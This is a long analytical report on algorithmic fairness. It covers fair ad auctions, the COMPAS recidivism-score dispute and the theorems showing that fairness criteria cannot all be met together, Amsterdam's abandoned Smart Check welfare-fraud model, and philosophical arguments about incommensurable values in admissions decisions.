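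The loss of relevant ads grows with the number of categories. Suppose nine specialists each match a different category of ad, and a generalist matches all nine. No specialist may see their matching ad more often than the generalist does, and the generalist has only one slot to divide among the nine ads. The specialists together therefore see at most one relevant ad on average. The generalist sees one more, for a total of two, while an unconstrained site could show ten. With c categories, the site can show at most 2/(c + 1) of the relevant ads it could show without the constraint.

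Chawla and colleagues propose letting people name the categories they care about. The site must then show each person at least as many ads from those categories, in total, as it shows anyone else. If Maya names jobs, she must see job ads at least as often as Tom does, whatever the seller offers. If she names baby goods, the original result is fair. A site whose users name one category each can guarantee only half the value of the highest bids. It loses nothing if it counts only the value of ads that people asked for.

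Within a category, Chawla and colleagues make individual fairness stricter by limiting the gap for every possible set of ads, not just for each ad. If Tom sees each of ten ads for well-paid jobs 8% of the time and an equally qualified woman sees each 3% of the time, the gap for each ad is only five points, but he sees an ad for a well-paid job 80% of the time and she sees one 30% of the time.

They also replace the auction that the highest bidder always wins with one in which a higher bid gives a better chance of winning, because otherwise a one-cent difference can decide the outcome. *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020) develops another auction for the same purpose, and *Individually-Fair Auctions for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search* (2022) extends both designs to pages with several slots. These auctions rely on advertisers bidding similarly for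 similar people. They wouldn't be enough to protect Maya, because the seller has a good reason to bid differently for her and Tom.

In Maya and Tom's case, the employer and the seller conflict because they compete for one ad slot. They can agree on every fact about Maya and Tom, and each can accept the other's metric as right for the other's task. In the dispute over raw and adjusted SAT scores, by contrast, two metrics compete to describe the same task. Drawing the task first satisfies both advertisers' requirements, so the requirements are mathematically compatible, although with many categories the ads may keep little of their value. A second slot would end the conflict. Dwork and Ilvento give a similar example of a school that offers free breakfast at the same time as an SAT class and could solve the problem by handing out breakfast in bags.

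None of this depends on values being incommensurable. The bids put both ads on a common scale, in dollars, and Maya misses the job ad because the site chooses between them on that scale. Dwork and Ilvento write that fairness in each task makes sense when outcomes are "distinct and incomparable", but they don't need to assume the outcomes are incomparable. Someone could think a job ad is worth exactly fifty baby-goods ads and still hold that equally qualified people should have an equal chance to hear about a job.

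If one kind of ad can make up for another, a fairness rule needs an exchange rate between them. Chawla and colleagues' rule counts all the categories a person names equally, so if Maya names both jobs and baby goods, the site can show her only baby goods and still satisfy the rule. She might object that one job ad is worth more to her than one pram ad, in which case the rule needs a different rate. Or she might object that no number of pram ads could make up for missing the job. Only the second objection suggests that the two have no common measure, and it doesn't prove this, because she might rank any chance of a job above any number of prams.

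## Court risk scores and Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

A second ad slot would have ended the conflict between the employer and the seller, but conflicts between group criteria are harder to escape when they come from arithmetic. Two examples are a risk score for criminal defendants in Florida and a model that Amsterdam built to check welfare applications.

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. It relies on a questionnaire that asks about topics such as past arrests, employment and housing, but not race. The developer, Northpointe, labelled scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) compared the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 with records of which defendants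 were arrested again within two years. It counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate: share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share labelled higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those labelled higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

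Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk label. White reoffenders were much more likely than black ones to have a low-risk label. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk label meant nearly the same thing for both groups, since 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with that label went on to reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reports that other researchers defended the tool because it was calibrated by race. ProPublica answered that things look very different to the defendants, particularly those it wrongly classified as future criminals.

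If a higher-risk label added 100 days in jail, the gap would mean that black defendants who would not have reoffended spend an average of 21 days longer in jail than white defendants who would not have reoffended, by Chouldechova's method.

All these figures depend on what counts as reoffending. ProPublica counted new arrests, so if the police arrest black residents more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also found that a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes how often the labels were right but has little effect on the error rates, so ProPublica's complaint about those rates still holds.

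The calibration defence applies to race but not to sex. Among people labelled high risk, 47.5% of the women and 61.2% of the men reoffended within two years, so a judge who read the label the same way for both sexes would have overestimated the women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Why the error rates differed

Chouldechova shows that no imperfect tool could have satisfied both sides, apart from one special case. Her proof uses four quantities, each calculated within one group:

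- p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags as higher risk.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom it does not flag.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them. That makes pN(1 − FNR) correct flags. The other (1 − p)N people do not reoffend, and the tool flags a share FPR of them, which makes (1 − p)N × FPR wrong flags. Since PPV is the share of flags that are correct, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore

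(1 − p)FPR / [p(1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

and rearranging gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the factor p/(1 − p) differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4. With a base rate of 0.5, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.40. With a base rate of 0.4, it is 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.6, or about 0.27.

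The equation forces some gap in the error rates, but not one as large as ProPublica found. If COMPAS had flagged the same share of white reoffenders as black ones, with the white PPV unchanged, the white false positive rate would have been 32% instead of 23%. About two fifths of the 21-point gap in false positive rates is therefore linked to the tool missing a larger share of white reoffenders. Some critics of ProPublica wanted to flag only scores above 7, but Chouldechova found that the error rates still differed substantially at that cut-off.

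Some pairs of criteria are compatible even when base rates differ. In the next table, a tool flags 50 of the 100 people in group A, where 50 reoffend. The other rows show ways to flag people in group B, which has 100 members and 40 reoffenders.

| What B has in common with A | People flagged | Flagged and reoffend | Flagged and do not | PPV | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Group A itself) | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
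| PPV and FNR | 40 | 24 | 16 | 60% | 27% | 40% |
| PPV and FPR | 60 | 36 | 24 | 60% | 40% | 10% |
| FPR and FNR | 48 | 24 | 24 | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| PPV and share flagged | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% | 33% | 25% |

Every row is arithmetically possible, but a real tool may not be able to achieve them all. Every row except the one with equal error rates requires better predictions for B than for A.

The special case is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly. Its PPV is 1, so its false positive rate is zero in both groups whatever their base rates, and its false negative rates can also be equal. If it flagged 60% of the reoffenders in each group and nobody else, it would seem to meet both sides' demands in the COMPAS dispute. But a low-risk label would mean different things in the two groups, because 29% of the unflagged people in A would reoffend, compared with 21% in B.

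*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) closed this gap with a theorem about scores of any kind. It considers three conditions. First, scores must be calibrated within each group, in the strict sense that a share v of the people with score v reoffend. Second, reoffenders must have the same average score in both groups. Third, non-reoffenders must also have the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three conditions only if perfect prediction is possible or the groups have equal reoffending rates.

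The proof is short. Let x be the average score of non-reoffenders and y that of reoffenders, both the same in the two groups. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of reoffenders in it. Dividing by the size of the group gives

(1 − p)x + py = p

With base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, this becomes x + y = 1 for one group and 3x + 2y = 2 for the other. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every non-reoffender scores 0 and every reoffender scores 1. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and have many solutions, including one in which everyone's score is the base rate.

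Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The smaller the permitted errors, the closer prediction must be to perfect or the base rates to equal.

### Fair predictions with unequal error rates

One response is to deny that fairness requires all the criteria. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Brian Hedden (2021) argues that, of the statistical criteria in the literature, only calibration might be necessary. He describes a prediction that seems perfectly fair but violates every criterion except calibration.

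Everyone gets a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then enters one of two rooms at random. The task is to predict whose coins will land heads. The obvious method uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at their labelled rates, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

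The false positive rate is nevertheless 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rate is 10% in A and 40% in B. Predictions of heads are right 75% of the time in A and 60% in B. Statistical parity also fails, because 60% of the people in A and 50% of those in B get a prediction of heads. Yet no method could predict better from the labels, and the predictions don't depend on which room a person is in. The method makes more mistakes in room B only because the coins there have a chance of heads closer to 50%.

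Hedden's case also shows that equal base rates don't guarantee that the best score meets the three conditions of Kleinberg and colleagues. Their theorem implies that some score meets all three here, but the best one does not. One score that does comes from picking about 89% of the people in room A at random, ignoring their labels and giving them all a score of 0.5. The scores remain calibrated, and the average scores for heads people and tails people now match those in room B. But this makes the predictions for room A much worse without improving those for room B.

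*People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden that Hertweck wrote with three colleagues. They accept that Hedden is right about coins, but point out that people differ from coins in how their behaviour is predicted. One could learn a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it a thousand times. A machine-learning model has too little data on any one person for this, so it predicts what someone will do from what other people did. Hertweck and colleagues hold that equal error rates and similar criteria could still be necessary for such models.

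This reply does not seem to apply to another version of Hedden's case, in which borrowers are assigned to rooms at random and a calibrated model predicts whether they will default on a loan, or any other behaviour. The model may well have different error rates in the two rooms, but it is not unfair to anyone because of their room. The random assignment is the weaker point in the analogy, because race, as Hedden acknowledges, is a basis of historical oppression and influences the features that a model uses. Predictions from the labelled coins also cannot be improved, whereas a court may have bought a questionnaire that works poorly for one group when a better one was available. Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of some other unfairness, and denies only that they are unfair in themselves.

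Even calibration can conflict with another attractive requirement, that scores ignore group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but all those in room A have a 10% chance of landing heads and all those in room B a 30% chance. A calibrated score must then depend on the room. Hedden would rather give up that requirement than calibration. The COMPAS figures for women raise the same issue, since a tool may need to take account of sex to be calibrated between the sexes.

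*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* rejects calibration as a necessary condition for fairness too. It argues that people do not consider a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring to be unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. If that is right, fairness requires none of the criteria that the theorems combine.

### Comparing matched defendants

Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, argues that equal error rates and equal PPV no longer conflict when they are restated for matched groups. Matching is a statistical method that selects comparable members of two groups, such as black and white defendants with the same age, sex and number of previous convictions. If the matched defendants are alike in everything relevant to reoffending, their base rates should be the same, and Chouldechova's equation no longer implies that their error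 rates must differ.

Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, found that matching black and white defendants in the COMPAS data greatly reduced the conflict between fairness criteria but did not eliminate it. In the 8,732 records they started with, the two groups' false positive rates differed by 22 percentage points and their false negative rates by 20. They then drew 1,000 pairs, each with one black and one white defendant of the same sex, age, number of previous convictions and charge. In these pairs, the gaps were 8 and 6 points, and the gap in positive predictive value fell from 5 points to 3.

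This evidence supports Beigang less strongly than it may appear to. Honenberger and colleagues could match defendants only on what the records contained, so paired defendants may have differed in other ways that affect reoffending. Matching also changed the population. About 29% of the original defendants had no previous convictions, compared with 51% of those in the pairs, and some records appeared up to seven times.

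It is also hard to decide what to match on. Someone who thinks that heavier policing gave black defendants longer records will not accept that a black defendant and a white defendant with three convictions each are comparable. The dispute over raw and adjusted SAT scores is the same. Restating a group criterion for matched people makes it depend on a judgement of who is similar, which is also the judgement that is difficult to make in individual fairness. Matching also changes nothing for black defendants as a whole, who are still wrongly labelled higher-risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants.

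### Changing the base rates

Otto Sahlgren proposes changing the base rates. *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, by Erman, Furendal and Möller, sets out his argument, which borrows a distinction between hard and soft constraints from political philosophy. Hard constraints, such as laws of logic, cannot be removed, while soft constraints, such as institutions, economic conditions and people's motives, make an outcome more or less likely but can change. The theorem is a hard constraint, but it applies only when base rates differ, and that difference is a soft constraint.

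Sahlgren suggests two ways to make equal base rates more feasible. Developers could build models for small local populations, where base rates may already be close, instead of one model for everybody. Society could also reduce differences in base rates over time, so that criteria that can't be satisfied together today can be later. For defendants, that might mean changing how the police make arrests as well as the causes of crime.

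Erman and colleagues agree that feasibility matters, but think it settles less than Sahlgren hopes. Almost any ideal is achievable in a small enough domain. A city might reasonably prefer a model that covers everyone and violates one criterion to a model that satisfies both in a single neighbourhood. It might also accept more unfairness now for less later. They add that some differences in base rates, such as those between people with different shoe sizes, may not matter at all. Such questions require moral argument in each case.

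Equal base rates would also help less than this debate suggests, because a court might still have to discard useful information to satisfy every criterion, as in Hedden's example of coins in two rooms. Hedden thinks real groups with equal base rates would probably have similar distributions of risk. If so, the court would lose less information than in his example.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, in 2019. That year, news emerged that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. The authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to show that it could do better. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the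 project using code and documents the city released, and the city ran tests for them on data it could not legally share. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the methods and figures.

Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworkers who decided which applications to send to investigators. An investigation could involve bank statements, a summons to city hall or a visit to the applicant's home, and more than half of investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality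 and age. It flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures of fairness for the city's first model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged (statistical parity) | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
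| Wrong flags as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate (1 − PPV), but harder on non-Dutch applicants by the other three measures. The city chose to equalise the false positive share, reasoning that needless investigations harm people and that this burden should fall evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as giving too much weight to the efficiency of the model's predictions and too little to the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

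The city's measure is the number of people wrongly flagged in each group as a share of the whole group, rather than as a share of those who had done nothing wrong. The table implies that 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data and 60% of the others had applications worth investigating. If the city wrongly flagged 15% of each group, it would meet its own standard, but among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the chance of a flag would be 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch applicants.

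City officials made this choice after consulting widely. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. Comments from the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, but in March 2022 the committee called for an end to the experiment. The elected city council learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, after years of work. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, thought officials were informing the council instead of asking it to decide.

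The first model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. To correct this, the city changed the weights of past cases in the training data. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from Western applicants and less to those from non-Western applicants, and it did the reverse among applications with nothing to investigate. This weakened the association between a migration background and errors in the data used to train the new model.

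The correction worked on test data, giving Western and non-Western applicants nearly equal false positive shares. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap also grew. The city had not checked how the model treated parents.

Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed and compares them to whack-a-mole, in which reducing one bias always increases another. This goes further than the theorems, which rule out meeting certain criteria together but do not prevent a poor model from improving on several of them at once. The city's criterion is also easier to reconcile with other criteria than equal error rates are. A group's false positive share is the share of people flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate. For Dutch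 applicants, this is 34.6% × 39.6% = 13.7%. Two groups with the same values for both factors therefore have the same false positive share, even if their base rates differ. The last row of the table for groups A and B is an example, with 20 wrong flags per 100 people in each group. To achieve this, Amsterdam would have needed better predictions for Dutch applicants than for others, and changing weights does not provide the information needed to make them.

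According to Lighthouse Reports, the city tested the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications from June to August 2023. The bias reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

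The cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low, because more than half the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off would have corrected the number of flags, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Chance may have contributed to the reversal, since the pilot was small and only wrongly flagged applicants count towards the measure of bias.

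In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify continuing with an algorithm that contained "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another year to improve the model but conceded that the city could not say for certain that it was not discriminating. The city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

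Amsterdam ended the project because of the model's performance, not because fairness criteria conflict. On new applicants, the model failed to meet the one criterion the city had chosen, and it also failed to reduce investigations. Caseworkers took over again, though the city's own analysis found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than men and non-Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, observed that returning to caseworkers was also a decision.

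### Impossibility and exchange rates

The theorems don't determine how much of one criterion to give up for another. With the same PPV and false negative rate as for group A, the tool wrongly flags 16 of the 100 people in group B. It could instead match both of A's error rates by making worse predictions for B. It would then catch the same number of reoffenders in B but wrongly flag 24 people. This would close a gap of 13 percentage points between the false positive rates, but eight more people in B would be wrongly flagged and no one in A would benefit.

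A judge who would accept one wrong flag to close each percentage point of the gap should make the change, but one who would accept only one for every two points should not, because closing the gap would then be worth fewer than seven wrong flags. Both judges have exact exchange rates, but another might find that no rate seems right. Hedden would say that closing the gap has no value in itself. The theorem is true in all these cases, so it cannot settle whether the values have a common measure.

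Researchers have put numbers on some of these trade-offs. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to flag a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as flagging someone wrongly. The range might be this wide because the researchers studied different crimes, valued the same harms differently or tried to measure something that has no precise value. The estimates also measure only the harm of errors in general, not how much it matters that errors fall equally on two groups.

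Amsterdam's officials never stated an exchange rate between wrongful investigations and the false discovery rate. They gave a reason for caring more about wrongful investigations, and then worked on that measure alone. Their choice could reflect a strict priority for one value over the other, which needs no exchange rate, or a rough sense that one mattered more. Nobody had to make that rough sense precise, because the city set no limit on how far the false discovery rate could worsen.

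The Participation Council's objection would have applied whichever fairness criterion the city chose. In its letter, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, which suggests that no saving could justify it, including the €2.4 million a year the city expected. But the council also called the algorithm "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That is a judgement about how much harm a given benefit can justify, so the council might have accepted the model if fraud had been more common.

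## An admissions committee that cannot rank two applicants

Amsterdam's officials never had to state an exchange rate between their fairness measures. Fleisher argues that no correct rate exists for many decisions, including some in college admissions. If he is right, no similarity metric could be accurate for those decisions. His argument starts from a puzzle about preferences that goes back to the 1950s.

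### A bonus that settles nothing

Adele has just finished a PhD and must choose between two jobs. She could work at a charity, relieving suffering and acting in solidarity with others, or become an assistant professor, teaching and doing research. She thinks all of this is morally valuable and cannot decide. Joseph offers her $20 to become a professor, to break the tie.

Fleisher thinks Adele could reasonably remain undecided, although she would rather be a professor with the $20 than without it. If the two jobs had been equally good, the $20 would have made the professorship the better one. The small-improvement argument has this general form:

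1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good either.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incommensurable values, Leonard Savage hinted at a version of this argument in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce presented one in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974. These versions were about people's preferences, but in the 1980s Derek Parfit, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joseph Raz used the argument to reach conclusions about value itself. Raz compared a successful career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist, and Chang, in the *Introduction* to a 1997 collection, raised the clarinettist's salary by ten dollars.

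Philosophers disagree about whether such options are incomparable, on a par, or merely vague in how they compare. Fleisher does not take sides, because he thinks each view implies that the underlying values have no common measure.

Decision theorists usually describe preferences with a utility function, which gives each option a real number so that a person prefers whichever option has the higher number. No utility function fits Adele. She does not prefer the professorship with the $20 to the charity, and she does not prefer the charity to the professorship without the $20, so

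u(professor + $20) ≤ u(charity) ≤ u(professor)

But she does prefer the professorship with the $20 to the professorship without it, which requires u(professor + $20) > u(professor).

Adele's preferences violate negative transitivity, which requires that someone who does not prefer A to B, and does not prefer B to C, also does not prefer A to C. This means that if A is better than C, any other option must be worse than A or better than C. Utilities expressed as numbers always meet this condition. If the professorship has a utility of 5, or 5.1 with the bonus, the charity's utility must be below 5.1 or above 5.

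### Bridget, Claire and 20 more SAT points

Fleisher then applies the argument to a university that wants to promote student success, intellectual achievement, a nurturing community and diversity. Its admissions committee has to choose between Bridget and Claire. Both have a grade average of 3.8 and an SAT score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity, and Claire has won several student science competitions. The committee ends its first meeting undecided. At the next meeting it learns that Claire has retaken the SAT and scored 1320.

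Fleisher thinks the committee could still find the choice hard without being irrational or doing anything wrong. If so, admitting Bridget and admitting Claire were not equally good to begin with, and at least some of the university's values are incommensurable.

To show what this means for individual fairness, Fleisher introduces Alice, the ideal student. An applicant's distance from Alice is therefore her distance from the ideal. A stands for Alice, B for Bridget, C for Claire with her first score, and C+ for Claire with 20 more points.

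1. The committee cannot decide between Bridget and Claire, so d(A, B) = d(A, C).
2. The 20 points do not sway it, so d(A, B) = d(A, C+).
3. Claire's application is clearly better with the higher score, so d(A, C+) < d(A, C).

The first two lines imply that d(A, C+) = d(A, C), which contradicts the third. Dropping the triangle inequality would not remove the contradiction, because the proof applies to any function that gives each pair of people a real number. Collecting more data would not remove it either if the committee already knows everything relevant about the applicants.

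### What indecision shows

Fleisher observes that the literature on individual fairness had not explicitly considered incommensurable values, but philosophers have published objections to the small-improvement argument in general. Donald Regan disputes its first premise. He believes that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. According to Chang, he objects that very different options are hard to compare, so people who cannot rank them are entitled to say only that they don't know which is better.

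Chang replies with the example of a philosophy department that has studied two candidates' work at length, consulted experts around the country and concluded that neither candidate is more talented. The department has positive evidence for this conclusion, not just a lack of evidence against it. Chang adds that the more often careful people reach such judgements, the less reason we have to dismiss them all as mistakes.

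Regan's objection fits Fleisher's committee better than it fits Chang's department, though this application is original analysis, not a published criticism. Fleisher describes the committee as "unsure which applicant would be better". Someone looking at two distant towers may also be unsure which is taller, and will still be unsure after hearing that one has grown by an inch. The towers still have exact heights, and being unsure is no reason to think those heights are equal. A committee that is merely unsure has no reason to assert the first two lines of the derivation.

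Fleisher could fix the example by supposing that the committee has read everything, interviewed both applicants and concluded that neither is better. He comes closer to this in his poster for the same paper, where he calls Bridget and Claire "on a par, so equally far from Alice".

A committee that thinks Bridget and Claire are on a par does not think they are equally far from the ideal, because parity works differently from equality. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, notes that philosophers typically think one item can be on a par with a second, and the second with a third, while the first is better than the third. Equal distances don't allow this. If Bridget's distance from Alice equals both of Claire's distances, then Claire's two distances are equal to each other.

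The equalities are better understood as requirements on the metric. If the committee has judged that neither applicant is closer to the ideal, a metric that placed one closer would conflict with that judgement. The metric must therefore make the distances equal, which leads to the contradiction. On this reading, the derivation is valid provided that the metric has to agree with the committee's judgements of merit.

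Some critics deny that such judgements are possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view that, as a matter of logic, one of any two things must be at least as tall, kind or good as the other, and that the same holds for every comparative. "More similar to Alice" is a comparative, so on this view either Bridget or Claire must be at least as similar to Alice as the other is, even if nobody can tell which.

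### Distance without a ranking

The next objection, also original to this report, is that a similarity metric can measure how alike two people are without ranking them. In the same way, the 345-mile distance between London and Glasgow does not rank the two cities. "Fairness Through Awareness," which introduced individual fairness, points out that two advertisers with opposite aims can use the same metric of creditworthiness.

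Fleisher writes that making Alice the ideal student merely simplifies the argument, but this assumption turns a judgement about whom to admit into a judgement about distance from Alice. Suppose Alice is instead an ordinary applicant who has volunteered for years and never entered a science competition. Bridget is clearly more like her than Claire is, but the committee can be sure of that without knowing which of the two to admit.

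The London and Glasgow example comes from Chang, who uses it to explain how two options can differ in value without either being better. The difference has a size but no direction. Chang also arranges options in a diamond, adapting a model by Adam Morton. The best option is at the top, the worst is at the bottom, and two options on a par are at the side corners. The vertical axis measures how much better one option is than another, and the horizontal axis measures differences that favour neither.

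Carlson objects to this analogy because distance belongs to pairs of things. One thing can be longer or heavier than another, but it cannot be "distancier". To bear on value, the distance would have to reflect something that each item has more or less of, such as how far north it is, and that would restore a ranking. This is a problem for Chang's account of value, but it helps defenders of similarity metrics. Similarity also belongs to pairs, and a metric does not require Claire to have more of any quantity than Bridget.

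This defence is limited, however, because distances from any one person can always be put in order. Once Alice is the ideal, a metric ranks everybody by closeness to her. Chang's diamond has the same difficulty if one treats it as an ordinary drawing, because moving Claire's corner up slightly for her 20 points also makes it higher than Bridget's.

A defender could reply that being closer to the ideal does not always make an applicant better, since people can fall short of it in different ways. But in individual fairness the distance also limits how differently two people may be treated. If d(A, C+) is smaller than d(A, B), the university may favour Alice over Bridget by more than it may favour her over Claire. A committee that cannot say whether Claire is now the better applicant will probably be unable to endorse this difference in limits. Fleisher could restate his argument in terms of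 permitted differences in treatment, without assuming that a metric measures merit.

### The exchange rate that remains

Even a metric that ranks nobody has to combine different kinds of difference. To see how, add some invented figures to Fleisher's case. Bridget has volunteered for three years, and Claire has won three competitions. Alice has done both and has an SAT score of 1600. If S is a person's SAT score, Y the years of volunteering and W the number of competitions won, a simple metric is

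d(x, y) = (|S_x − S_y| + v|Y_x − Y_y| + w|W_x − W_y|) / 1,000

Here v and w are exchange rates. A year of volunteering counts for v SAT points, and a win counts for w. The next table gives the distances for three choices of v and w.

| Points per year of volunteering (v) | Points per win (w) | Alice to Bridget | Alice to Claire | Alice to Claire with 1320 | Bridget to Claire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
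| 40 | 60 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

Each row is a consistent metric, but none matches the committee's judgements. With the first set of rates, Claire is closer to Alice than Bridget is, whichever score Claire has. With equal rates, the two are tied until the extra 20 points bring Claire closer. With the last set, Bridget is closer in both cases.

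The choice of rates also affects how the university is allowed to treat applicants. Suppose Alice is certain of a place, and difference in treatment is measured as the difference between two applicants' chances of admission. Bridget must then have at least a 52% chance under the first set of rates and at least a 58% chance under the last. If achievement and community have no common measure, no set of rates is correct. The objection about ranking doesn't affect this part of Fleisher's argument, which depends only on the need for a single number for each pair of applicants.

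Researchers are still looking for a single metric. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) presents an algorithm that learns one from judgments about whether one person is more similar to a second person or a third. Fleisher's committee could not make that judgment about Alice, Bridget and Claire.

### Rankings with gaps

Fleisher considers the reply that we could replace numbers with a partial order, a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked. He finds this promising but has two doubts. A partial order does not represent how large a difference is, so it can constrain treatment only weakly. It would also have to treat Bridget, Claire and Claire with 1320 as tied, which is a distortion because Claire's application is clearly better with the higher score.

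The second doubt seems mistaken, because two applicants can be unranked without being tied, although this answer is original analysis. Carlson, for example, treats "better than" as a strict partial order, which means only that it is transitive and that no two things can each be better than the other. A ranking that puts Claire with 1320 above Claire with 1300, and does not rank Bridget against either, meets both conditions. The distortion would be forced only if the ranking had to place every applicant above, below or level with every other.

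The first doubt is more serious. If we can't measure how much applicants differ, about the most we can require is that people who are more similar to Alice get treatment at least as similar to hers. Claire's chance of admission would then have to be at least as high with a score of 1320 as with 1300. A university could satisfy this by giving Alice a 100% chance and Claire a 1% chance with 1320 and no chance with 1300. Bridget's chance could be anything. A partial order cannot limit the size of such gaps the way the Lipschitz condition does.

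### Sets of utilities

Economists faced the same difficulty with preferences and found a way to keep representing them with numbers. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose theorem is the basis of modern utility theory, conceded that people may not always be able to decide which of two options they prefer. They suggested that a theory that allowed for this would need a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but did not develop one.

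*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a theory that does not assume people can compare every pair of options. The aim is to find a single utility function that gives a higher number to whichever of two options a person prefers, and the same number to both if she is indifferent. In a 1964 correction, Aumann reported that one theorem was false as stated. It holds under stronger assumptions, for instance if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences.

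A function of this kind could give Adele's charity job 9, the professorship 9 and the professorship with the bonus 9.01. It respects her one clear preference, but it also ranks the professorship with the bonus above the charity, which she does not. Manolo (2002), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, identifies this as a major disadvantage of Aumann's approach. One cannot recover a person's preferences from the function, because it conceals where she was undecided. (The name is a pseudonym on a working version of a paper by three economists.)

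The published version, by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, uses a whole set U of utility functions. They study preferences over lotteries, which give various prizes with various probabilities. A person finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q when every function in the set agrees:

p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U

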